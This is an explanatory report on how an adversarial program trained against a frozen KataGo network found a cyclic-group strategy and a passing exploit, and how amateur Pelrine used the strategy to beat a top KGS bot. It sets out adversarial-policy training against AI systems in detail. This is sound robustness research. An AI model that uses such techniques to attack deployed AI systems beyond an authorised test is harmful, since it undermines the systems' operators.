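# How amateur Go players beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy found by a machine

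## Go, its ranks, and how programs came to beat professionals

The cyclic strategy lets human players beat Go programs that are stronger than any human. The player lures the program into closing a ring of its stones around some of the player's own, surrounds the ring, and captures it before the program defends. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy from that program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based bot without computer help during play, although by any ordinary measure of strength he should have lost nearly all of them.

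### Stones, liberties and capture

Two people play Go on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, starting with Black. Stones never move once placed. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both players pass in succession.

A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a line; diagonals don't count. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group removes the whole group from the board.

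Suppose a lone white stone stands on E5, with columns lettered and rows numbered. Its liberties are D5, F5, E4 and E6. Black plays D5, F5 and E6 while White plays elsewhere, which leaves only E4. Black can now capture the stone by playing E4, unless it is White's turn and she plays there first, forming a two-stone group with three liberties (D4, F4 and E3). The same rule applies to groups of any size, so even a group of forty stones can be captured in a single move if it has only one liberty left.

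A group becomes permanently safe by making two separate eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that the group encloses. An enemy stone inside a one-point eye has no liberties, so the opponent can usefully play there only if the move fills the group's last liberty and captures it. The opponent can therefore still capture a group with one eye, but only after filling all its outside liberties. If the group has two eyes, it always has a liberty left in one when the opponent tries to fill the other, so it cannot be captured. Players call such a group alive. A group is dead if it cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or save itself by capturing enemy stones. Experienced players rarely use moves to capture a dead group, so its stones may stay on the board.

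Often two neighbouring enemy groups both lack two eyes and neither can escape. The players then race to capture each other's group, and in simple cases they can predict the winner by counting liberties. If each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five beats a group with four no matter who starts.

Under area scoring, a player gets one point for each of her stones on the board and each empty point that only her stones enclose. White also gets komi, a fixed bonus for moving second. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5, so if the players divide all 361 points between them, Black needs 184 to win by half a point.

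At the end of a game, two human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs usually play under rules that score the board automatically. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set written for computers. Their version counts the stones as they stand, except that it first removes enemy stones inside groups that no sequence of enemy moves could capture.

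The last rule concerns repetition. In some shapes, Black can capture a single stone, White can immediately capture the capturing stone, and the two could repeat this forever. Most rule sets prevent this with a superko rule. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, while situational superko forbids it only if the same player would also be next to move.

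### Ranks, handicaps and ratings

Amateur ranks start at around 30 kyu for a beginner, count down to 1 kyu as the player improves, and then count up from 1 dan. On KGS, an online Go server, official ranks stop at 9 dan. A 17 kyu player is a novice. Pelrine, an amateur of about 6 dan, is a strong club or tournament player. Professional associations award ranks on a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, and a low professional dan usually means a stronger player than the same number on the amateur scale.

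Players of different strength can balance a game with handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, each of which makes up for roughly one amateur rank. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

For finer comparisons, researchers use Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into an expected win rate. If player A's rating is *D* points above player B's, A's expected share of wins is

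$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

When two players have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-rated player's chance rises to 60% with a gap of 70 points, 80% with 240 and about 91% with 400. The formula also works in reverse, so we can estimate the rating gap between two programs from the results of a long enough match.

Elo rates every player on a single scale, which assumes that players can be ranked in order from weakest to strongest. If A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, the results are non-transitive and no set of ratings can fit them. This causes little trouble among human players, but it matters a good deal for a program with a specific weakness, because its rating comes from opponents who never found the weakness.

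### How KataGo and Leela Zero choose a move

Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and about 250 possible moves at a typical turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no program can check every possibility. Hand-written rules for judging a position worked well in chess but failed in Go, where a stone's value depends on much of the rest of the board. Earlier programs judged positions by playing out random continuations, but they never reached professional strength. The superhuman programs in this report use neural networks that learn to judge positions.

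KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019. Volunteers now supply the computing power for its training, and many professionals study with it. Leela Zero is an older open-source program. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes it as a community effort to replicate AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, using time that contributors donated on their graphics processors (GPUs). KataGo and Leela Zero choose moves in broadly the same way.

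The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, which gives a list of plausible candidates. The value network estimates the chance of winning from that position. In practice these are two outputs, or "heads", of a single network. KataGo has several more heads, such as one that predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, but these only speed up training.

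Tree search combines the two. The tree starts with the current position and grows by one position at a time. On each pass the search walks down from the top, picking a move at every step, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and its value enters the running average of every position on the path above it. On the program's own turns, the search picks the move *c* with the highest value of

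$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here *V̄(c)* is the average value of the positions examined so far after move *c*, and *P(c)* is the probability the policy network gave the move. *N* is the number of positions in the tree from the current point down, *n(c)* is the number below *c*, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search instead picks the move that looks worst for the program.

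The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them. If α is 1 and *N* is 101, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 2, which is large when values run from 0 to 1, so the search will try it soon. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01 and may not be searched for a very long time. Search is therefore a partial check on the networks. It can correct their initial assessment of a move by looking further ahead, but the networks determine which moves it examines and supply most of the values it averages.

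When the search stops, the program generally plays the move with the most positions examined below it. The visit count is the number of positions examined before each move. With one visit, the program does no search and plays straight from the policy network. More visits make it stronger, with Elo rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count. Extrapolating that trend, Wang and colleagues estimated that one KataGo network would gain about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or close to 150 points per doubling. More visits also take longer, and ten million take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

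The networks learn through self-play, meaning that the program plays huge numbers of games against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the policy network to imitate the moves chosen by the full tree search, and the value network to predict the winner. Better networks improve the search, which then provides better training targets for the next round. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from 30 million positions from games by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games in 2017. KataGo also learns through self-play without human games, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

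So this kind of program learns about the positions its own play tends to produce. Wu makes a partial exception for KataGo. According to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches.

### The evidence that programs are stronger than people

Before 2015 the best programs played at amateur dan level. Two of them, Zen and Crazy Stone, had beaten 9 dan professionals, but only with four or five handicap stones. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and the European champion, by five games to zero without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9 dan professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version won 60 online games against top professionals in late 2016 and early 2017, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, by three games to zero.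 It won one of those three games by only half a point, but that margin is weak evidence that the game was close, because AlphaGo plays to maximize its chance of winning and freely gives up points when it is ahead.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo after that match, so evidence that the public programs can beat professionals has to come from other games. The best evidence comes from ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation that trained for two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. It played 20 games against four professionals ranked third, fifth, 23rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. The result is strong, but the sample is fairly small. A player with a true win rate of 83% would still win 20 in a row about one time in forty, so the 95% confidence interval for ELF OpenGo's win rate against these players extends down to 83%.

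For KataGo, Wang and colleagues built a chain of comparisons starting from the top-rated human on goratings.org, a site that rates professional players.

| Player or program | Change in Elo | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human in 2022 | | 3845 |
| ELF OpenGo, early model, 80,000 visits | +400 | 4245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final model, 80,000 visits | +150 | 4395 |
| KataGo's best network of 2019, 80,000 visits | taken as equal | 4395 |
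| The same network, 1,600 visits | −834 | 3561 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, no search | −823 | 2738 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 8 visits | +325 | 3063 |
| KataGo's 2022 network, 512 visits | +1437 | 4500 |

Some of these links are well supported. The step between the two KataGo networks is based on 3,200 games, of which the newer network, playing without search, won 27. Matches also support the step from ELF OpenGo to KataGo. In one, reported in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo won 246 of 400 games, a lead of about 81 Elo points. Wang and colleagues treated the two programs as equal, which if anything understates KataGo's strength.

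The anchor at the top of the scale is less certain. The first 400 points assume that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of its games against the best human alive, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that 20 straight wins don't quite establish this. Assuming 83% instead lowers every program's rating in the table by roughly 120 points.

At the bottom of the chain, KataGo without any search is about as strong as a weak professional. Rankings on the KGS server independently give about the same estimate. Three bots running a slightly older network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there, near players from the European top 100. These rankings are an imperfect measure because people play less seriously on KGS than in tournaments, and some may cheat by consulting a program. People can also play the same bot repeatedly until they learn its habits, while the bot cannot learn theirs.

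Wang and colleagues rank the 2022 network among the world's top 500 players at 8 visits and above every human at more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, it leads the top human by 655 points, which gives it an expected win rate of about 98%, or still above 95% after the 120-point correction.

The lower threshold of 64 visits is for a newer network, from December 2023. Tseng and colleagues played it against several older KataGo networks at a range of visit counts and fitted Elo ratings to the results. At 64 visits it rated 1,213 points above the 2022 network without search. They added this to the earlier figure of 2738 and got 3951, against a highest human rating on record of 3877. Any error in the old estimate therefore carries over to the new one, and a lead of 74 points implies a win rate of only about 60%. "Superhuman at 64 visits" is best read as slightly stronger than the strongest human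 on record. The program needs a few hundred visits or more to have a comfortable lead.

Tseng and colleagues also ran a small, direct test of the rating scale against people. They built a Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and estimated its rating at 3848 with the settings they used, about the level of a top professional. It played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, mostly against humans who received one to six handicap stones, and reached ninth place on the server. The researchers also paid two professionals to play it. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7 dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4 dan. Li won the first with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed this opening until Wu added positions from it to the training games, and the new program had trained without those positions. Li avoided the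 opening in the second game at the researchers' request and lost.

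## How a search program found the strategy and a person learned it

Ryan Li beat the transformer program with the Flying Dagger, an opening that Go players already knew was hard for programs. Wang's team trained a second program to look for an unknown weakness in KataGo.

### Training against a frozen victim

KataGo trains by playing itself, whereas the adversary trained by playing KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on its own moves from those games. Including KataGo's moves would have trained it to imitate KataGo rather than to beat it.

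During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its one advantage was query access, which let it run KataGo's network on any position and read the result without seeing the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can do the same.

The adversary used this access in its search. An ordinary tree search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network, which is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but inaccurate against a different program. So the adversary chose its own moves in the tree much as KataGo does, but on KataGo's turns it ran KataGo's policy network and drew a reply at random from the resulting probabilities. This makes the search good at finding traps, because it keeps a trap that KataGo is unlikely to avoid, while a normal search drops a trap once it finds the reply that avoids it.

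The method is less accurate when KataGo searches, because the policy network alone plays like KataGo at one visit and is weaker than KataGo with more. The researchers also wrote a version that runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search then takes roughly 4,096 times as much computation, so the main results come from the version that uses only the policy network, with 600 visits per move.

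The adversary's network started with random weights. The researchers had ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and they thought a random start was more likely to find strange weaknesses than to produce a slightly better Go player. The network was small, and KataGo's needed nearly 50 times as much computation per position.

The adversary started as a random network, which loses practically every game against KataGo, so at first it could not learn from the results alone. It could still learn from lost games because it also trained on KataGo's extra targets, such as which player ends up owning each point. Networks from KataGo's whole training history are public, so the researchers started the adversary against a weak early one and moved it to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the 2022 network playing without search, they raised that network's search visits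 in steps from 2 to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

### The passing attack and the rule that blocked it

The first training run used only victims that played without search and took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor). That is 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo's 2022 network. The resulting adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network when it played without search.

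The adversary won on a scoring technicality. It took a corner for itself and left stones scattered through the huge area that KataGo controlled. Human players would have removed those stones as dead, but the automatic scoring left them in place, so KataGo got no points for the empty space around them. KataGo had time to capture the stones but passed instead, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

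KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games. It did not pass in the other three, and it won them. After its last move before passing, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and the average forecast was a win by about 134 points. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

KataGo has optional settings that encourage it to pass when a game is clearly over, as people do, but the researchers had switched them off. KataGo had also trained on these rules. Both facts count against the suspicion of some observers that it was only following human etiquette. The attack was fragile, however. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, it lost only about 15% of the games.

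The researchers blocked the attack by adding a fixed rule to KataGo's code that lets the program pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is permanently its own. With the rule, KataGo played about as well as before and won all 1,000 games against the adversary. But the rule created a small weakness in seki, a standoff where whichever side plays first loses its stones. The right choice there is often to pass, and the patched program couldn't. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such standoffs, though it lost to the version of KataGo without the rule.

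### The second run and its win rates

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The run looked hopeless at first, and the team considered cancelling it but let it continue because some GPUs were idle. A few days later the win rate jumped. The new adversary, which did not rely on passing, got KataGo to build a cyclic group (a connected group that closes into a ring around enemy stones) and then captured that group.

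| Version of KataGo's 2022 network | Visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched program rule out the possibility that the patch introduced the fault. At 4,096 visits KataGo is far stronger than any human, so the adversary's 973 wins in 1,000 games are about as clear a result as this field produces. The last two figures are less precise. Winning 36 of 50 games is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 84%, and fifty games are too few to tell 82% from 72%. KataGo also had to split those large searches among many parallel threads, which weakens its play somewhat at a given number of visits. Still, even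 at the low end of the range, the adversary wins more than half its games at 10 million visits.

The adversary gives up most of the board and relies on a single capture to win, so when it loses, it loses badly. In the sample games at 4,096 visits in *Cyclic attack*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, most of its wins are by more than 100 points and its two losses are by 155.5 and 231.5. The capture needs room, and although the adversary also trained on smaller boards, it built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

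Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo. The estimate for KataGo is low, so the true share may be smaller. Most of the adversary's compute was used in the late stages, when every game required a deep search by KataGo. The adversary trained on about one million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

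The adversary was still a weak player in general. FAR AI's *Human games* records it losing to a novice, and without further training it won only a few per cent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching beyond 600 didn't help. This made it more plausible that a person could copy the strategy, since people couldn't copy one that depended on reading far ahead.

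### One game, move by move

In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Pelrine comments on a typical game between a slightly earlier version of the adversary, playing White, and the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits.

White plays poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human in Black's place would also be well ahead. On move 20 White starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the group is dead. White's other moves are mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because a program that is already strong in an area can safely leave moves there unanswered.

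On move 74 White begins to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones in the top left, which by now form a ring. The four white stones and those added to them later sit inside the ring, and a looser wall of white stones closes in from outside.

KataGo could still have saved the ring as late as move 189, and it would have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it could no longer save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

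KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning usually stay above 99% for most of such a game and then collapse, often a single move before the capture, but they can also swing widely. In a second game, at 4,096 visits, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on its next turn. By move 254 the estimate was back above 99%. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and dropped for the last time at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The players were fighting a ko, the kind of repeated single-stone capture that superko rules limit. Each threat in such a fight postpones the capture by a move or two, which may be why KataGo repeatedly stopped detecting the danger. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

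Pelrine also went through ten games that the adversary lost. In every one the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo escape, sometimes because its search treated KataGo as a program that does not look ahead and so predicted that KataGo would fail to defend. In the other six KataGo broke out, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. A program with a large lead often plays such moves to tidy up, so these escapes are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the threat.

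### Why the networks misjudge rings

Wu has proposed an explanation, which remains unproven. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer every point on the board receives information only from the points right around it. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass running totals from stone to stone over many layers. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Wu describes a stone that receives a count of three from its east side, adds a liberty of its own and passes four on to the west. This gives the right total when a group branches like a tree, because every count eventually reaches a dead end. In a ring, the counts can keep circulating and add the same liberties again, so the network might count twelve or eighteen liberties for a ring that has six, enough to win most races to capture. A correct method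 would have to keep track of the stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu guesses that large rings in real danger come up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, too few for training to favour the harder method. The tiny ring around a one-point eye causes no trouble, because it appears constantly and a few layers can cover the whole ring.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad outline. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another player objected that he was guessing about a black box, and Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" His best evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring but keeps the stones inside it surrounded. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test. They swapped the colour of one stone to open or close a ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group, and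 the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. They also found a few channels deep in the network whose activity depends on whether the ring is closed.

These tests strongly suggest that the closed ring causes the error, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. The transformer program described in the last section does not pass information from neighbour to neighbour in this way, yet it also loses to the cyclic strategy, according to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*. So convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

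A player can use the misjudgement without knowing its cause. One post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, recommends treating it as a consistent evaluation error. The program rates a ring as safer than it is, no matter who owns it, so it will play elsewhere while an opponent surrounds its ring.

### From game records to a plan

Wang and colleagues reduce the strategy to a few steps that a person can carry out:

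1. Build an inside group, a handful of stones in a place where the program can surround them. They need not be able to live.
2. Let the program surround them, or lure it into doing so, until its stones form a ring. If one gap remains, the player can arrange the position so that filling the gap is the program's best move.
3. Surround the ring from outside. The wall can be loose and have weak points, as long as the program doesn't use them.
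4. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Under area scoring, the program loses a point for each captured stone and the player usually gains one, so capturing a ring of 40 stones shifts the score by about 80 points. That margin allows for a good deal of sloppy play elsewhere.

The fourth step is the hard one, because a program that searches will find a capture that is only a few moves away. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 at 10 million, the researchers counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game until the capture. The average was 6.4 moves at the lower setting and 8.4 at the higher one. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. So when the program searches more, the player must make the ring's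 capture unavoidable further in advance.

The adversary did not play this way from the beginning. At regular intervals during its training, Pelrine sampled five of its games against each of four versions of KataGo. Early on, it beat only the weakest version, by capturing groups whose liberties KataGo had misjudged. He could find no consistent strategy in these games that a human could understand.

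A pattern appeared at around 220 million training steps. The adversary would lure KataGo into making one large group with few liberties, then surround it with kos and with single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. The large group was only sometimes a ring. Often KataGo filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and lost everything on the next move. A person could follow this pattern, but it would have been little use because the adversary still won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

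The adversary mostly used rings from about 270 million training steps onward. It still struggled when KataGo used search until nearly 500 million steps, apparently because its captures came too soon after KataGo's mistake. Pelrine found that successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. Towards the end of training, this gap grew longer and the adversary's win rate rose.

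The attack thus became easier for people to understand as it became stronger. One plausible reason is that search corrects short tactical oversights, so training against deeper search left only a slow plan, built around one large feature of the board, that a person can follow. This explanation is an inference from a single training run, and only one person judged what a human could understand.

Very little is recorded about how Pelrine learned the strategy from these games. Wang and colleagues state that he studied the adversary's game records and then played without help from any program. They do not say how many games he studied, how long it took, how often he failed in practice or how much of his analysis he did before his own wins. His strength as a player surely helped him fight around the ring and hold territory elsewhere. Besides the game records, he had Wu's suggestion that KataGo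 misjudged closed rings.

Chess offers a better-documented case of people learning from a superhuman program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another program could learn and that human games lacked, and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then did better on new ones. The sample was tiny, but the researchers measured the grandmasters' play before and after the lesson, which nobody did with Pelrine. The grandmasters learned ideas from a program that plays chess superbly, whereas Pelrine learned about a weakness in a particular family of Go programs from a program that plays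 Go badly.

### Whether the machine was needed

Wu knew about the misjudgement before the adversary existed. In the thread that RobertJasiek started, he recalled, from memory a couple of years later, that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, another open-source program, "in like 2020 or 2021", and that all of them misjudged rings in the same way. In a post that luigi quoted in another forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu said that programs were already known to misjudge the "two-headed dragon", Go players' name for this kind of ring-shaped group, and that the adversary was merely the first program anyone had built to play for such positions.

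Wang and colleagues say that they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary, and that to their knowledge nobody had exploited it before. The two accounts are compatible. Wu knew that programs misjudge a certain kind of position, but beating a program also requires a way to reach such a position from an empty board, against an opponent that can play anywhere, and nobody is known to have had one.

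The project began with a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the team, built by hand. Black can always win from it simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time. Dennis had therefore already found a blind spot in KataGo without training an adversary, but the position looks nothing like a real game and offered no way to beat the program from the first move.

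People might have found the rest by themselves. The plan is short, and a strong amateur with Wu's test positions might have worked it out in a few weeks. But KataGo's many users had years to stumble on it, and no one reported anything like it. That is some evidence that they wouldn't have found it, though perhaps not much, since most of them wanted to learn from the program and had little reason to spend weeks looking for ways to defeat it.

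The researchers tested several simple fixed strategies, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring the opponent. The best of them won 45% of its games as White against the unpatched KataGo without search, but none worked well once KataGo searched with even 4 visits per move.

A human experimenter would also have seen almost no sign that the strategy was working. It starts with moves that any teacher would correct, and KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning typically stays above 99% until just before the capture. Someone who judged the idea by that estimate would have given up long before the end. The adversary could persist because its training rewarded final results over about a million games. Timbers and colleagues, a DeepMind team working on the same problem at about the same time, also trained a program to do the searching, and it won 65% of its games against a copy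 of AlphaZero at 800 visits.

A person could probably have found the strategy without the machine, especially someone who already knew what Wu knew. But no one is known to have found the whole strategy unaided. People had missed how to make a rare position appear in game after game, and the machine's training supplied that part.

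## The games against the strongest bot on the KGS server

The adversary beat KataGo using tree search and query access. Pelrine had neither when he tried the same strategy against JBXKata005, a bot that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server. He won 14 of 15 even games, then also won while giving the bot up to nine handicap stones.

### The player, the bot and the conditions

Wang and colleagues list Pelrine as a co-author and call him their "resident Go expert". His work included analysing the adversary's games and trying the strategy by hand against different programs. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* gives his rank as 6 dan. He is an amateur because he holds no professional rank, but few people who take up Go reach 6 dan.

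The team uses the word "amateur" for two players who are many ranks apart. In the paper, the amateur who beats the adversary is Tony Wang, a novice, and Pelrine is an expert. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the team's account for general readers, calls Pelrine an amateur too.

JBXKata005 used a custom implementation of KataGo. It held the rank of 9 dan, the highest on KGS, and was the strongest bot that people could play there at the time. Its exact strength is uncertain because the scale stops at 9 dan, and Wang and colleagues don't say which network the bot used or how many visits it made per move. Bots that ran KataGo without any search ranked in the low thirties on KGS, near strong European players, so the best bot on the server was probably at least as strong as a good professional and may well have been superhuman.

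Wang and colleagues say the games were played under "standard human conditions". Pelrine could see only the bot's moves. He had no access to its weights or its policy network's output, and no large collection of its games to learn from. The adversary had query access and about a million training games. Gleave and colleagues point out that someone who can query one program can prepare an attack on a similar one that they can only play against.

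The paper and FAR AI's notes on the games give no dates. Gleave and colleagues write that Pelrine defeated KataGo in 2022, without saying which games they mean, and the press reported the 14 wins in February 2023. The timing matters because KataGo's developers began adding positions with threatened rings to its training in mid-December 2022 to correct the weakness. When RobertJasiek asked on a Go forum which program Pelrine had beaten, another player, gennan, guessed that the KataGo bots on KGS had not yet received the newer networks. Nobody in the thread confirmed this. If gennan was right, JBXKata005 had no training against the strategy.

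### What "without computer help" covered

According to FAR AI, Pelrine studied the adversary's game records beforehand but had no algorithmic assistance during the games, so no program suggested moves, counted liberties or evaluated the position for him. But he already had the plan, which had come out of the adversary's long training run.

A commenter under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* thought this changed the meaning of the result, because people had carried out a strategy that an expensive training run found for them rather than outplaying KataGo themselves. The commenter imagined someone who could query a simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, millions of times and train a program to find a way to beat him. If that person then won a game against Carlsen, the commenter thought it would be borderline whether the person or the machine had beaten him. Another reader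 replied that they would certainly study Carlsen's games with a computer before playing him, and would use any refutation it found.

The objection is right that Pelrine is not a better Go player than JBXKata005, and nobody on the team claims that he is. The team claims that a person can learn the strategy and then carry it out alone, in real time, against an opponent that chooses its own moves, and the objection is weaker against that claim. The comparison with Carlsen also ignores that, if he lost to a prepared opening, he would look for the mistake and avoid it next time. The bot did not learn from its games against Pelrine, so it still had the same weakness at the fifteenth attack.

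We also have only the team's word that Pelrine played unaided, since the paper describes no supervision and cheating online is easy. But an ordinary Go program, which is what people usually cheat with, would have been little help in these games, because KataGo rates the ring as safe and would have recommended against much of what he did. Other players have since won with the same strategy, which makes it more plausible that he needed no help.

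### How much fifteen games can support

Fourteen wins in 15 games is a win rate of 93%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99.8% (Clopper-Pearson, the method Wang and colleagues also use for the adversary's results). A player who wins 68% of games in the long run would still win at least 14 of 15 about one time in forty, and a player who wins 99.8% would lose at least one of 15 about as rarely. The score is therefore consistent with beating the bot only two times in three or with almost never losing to it.

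Luck can't explain Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games. A player with an even chance in every game would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning at least 14 of 15, and in ordinary play Pelrine's chance against this bot would have been far below even. Wang and colleagues don't say whether he fixed the number of games in advance or played practice games that they left out. Choosing when to stop or omitting practice games might have inflated the score, but not by enough to explain it. Even if he had played 100 games with an even chance in each and reported only his best run of 15, the probability of any such run containing at least 14 wins would still be below 5%.

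Under the Elo formula, a 93% win rate corresponds to a lead of 458 points for Pelrine, and the bottom of the interval corresponds to a lead of 131. The two players' ranks, which come from games against many opponents, clearly indicate that the bot is stronger, although these 15 games alone would suggest that Pelrine is much stronger. This is the non-transitive pattern described earlier, with a human in the adversary's place.

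The interval accounts only for chance variation in games between Pelrine and this bot. It doesn't show how a 1 dan player would do with the same plan, or how Pelrine would do against a program with a different network. The games were also less independent than the calculation assumes, because Pelrine used the same plan against the same weakness each time and could get used to how the bot played. A general claim about Go programs would need more players and more programs. But one example is enough to show that a server's top-ranked bot can lose most of its games against a player it should beat, and 15 games are plenty to establish that example.

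In a comment on behalf of the team under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers said that the cyclic strategy was, to their knowledge, the first to beat top programs consistently without repeating specific sequences. Some programs play almost the same moves whenever they see the same position, so a patient opponent can find one winning game and replay it. That would be a much less interesting explanation of the result. Pelrine's handicap games support the researcher's claim, because a game that starts with three, five or nine stones on the board can't be a replay of one that started with none.

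### An even game, move by move

Wang and colleagues comment on four positions from one of the even games, in which Pelrine played Black and so made the odd-numbered moves.

By move 41, the outline of the future ring was in place in the lower right of the board. The bot had made 20 moves, and nothing was wrong with its position yet. It could have left the ring open, connected those stones to a safe group, or made two eyes with them later. By ordinary standards none of this was urgent, because the black stones it was surrounding looked like the ones in trouble.

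By move 133, Pelrine had finished a loose wall around the ring. The wall was the weak part of his position. The bot could have tried to push through its gaps, cut off and capture some of its stones, or make two eyes inside it. When KataGo beat the adversary, it often did so by breaking through such a wall. JBXKata005 had 28 turns before the next position that Wang and colleagues show, and at some point in those turns it lost its last chance to save the ring.

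At move 189, the ring still had several liberties but could no longer avoid capture, and Wang and colleagues consider the game decided here. At best, the bot could give up the ring and take points elsewhere while Pelrine spent turns filling the ring's liberties.

Forty-eight moves later, at move 237, the bot resigned. Pelrine had captured the ring, and no move left to the bot would have changed the result.

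The capture came 48 moves after move 189, a long delay. In the adversary's wins against KataGo, the average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture was under nine moves, even at 10 million visits. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted the fastest possible capture in those games, plus any moves KataGo used to postpone it, whereas the 48 moves are the ones the players made. Still, Pelrine seems to have made the capture inevitable well before it happened, as a player must against a program that searches ahead. Wu gave a similar account of KataGo's partly corrected networks in the thread that RobertJasiek started. He wrote that they had improved mainly in positions a few moves from the capture, so he expected them to remain "quite exploitable" by a player who made the capture inevitable much earlier.

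### The game he lost

Pelrine's trap also worked in the one game he lost. FAR AI records that he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points on the rest of the board to win. He therefore captured the ring in all 15 games, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 78% to 100%.

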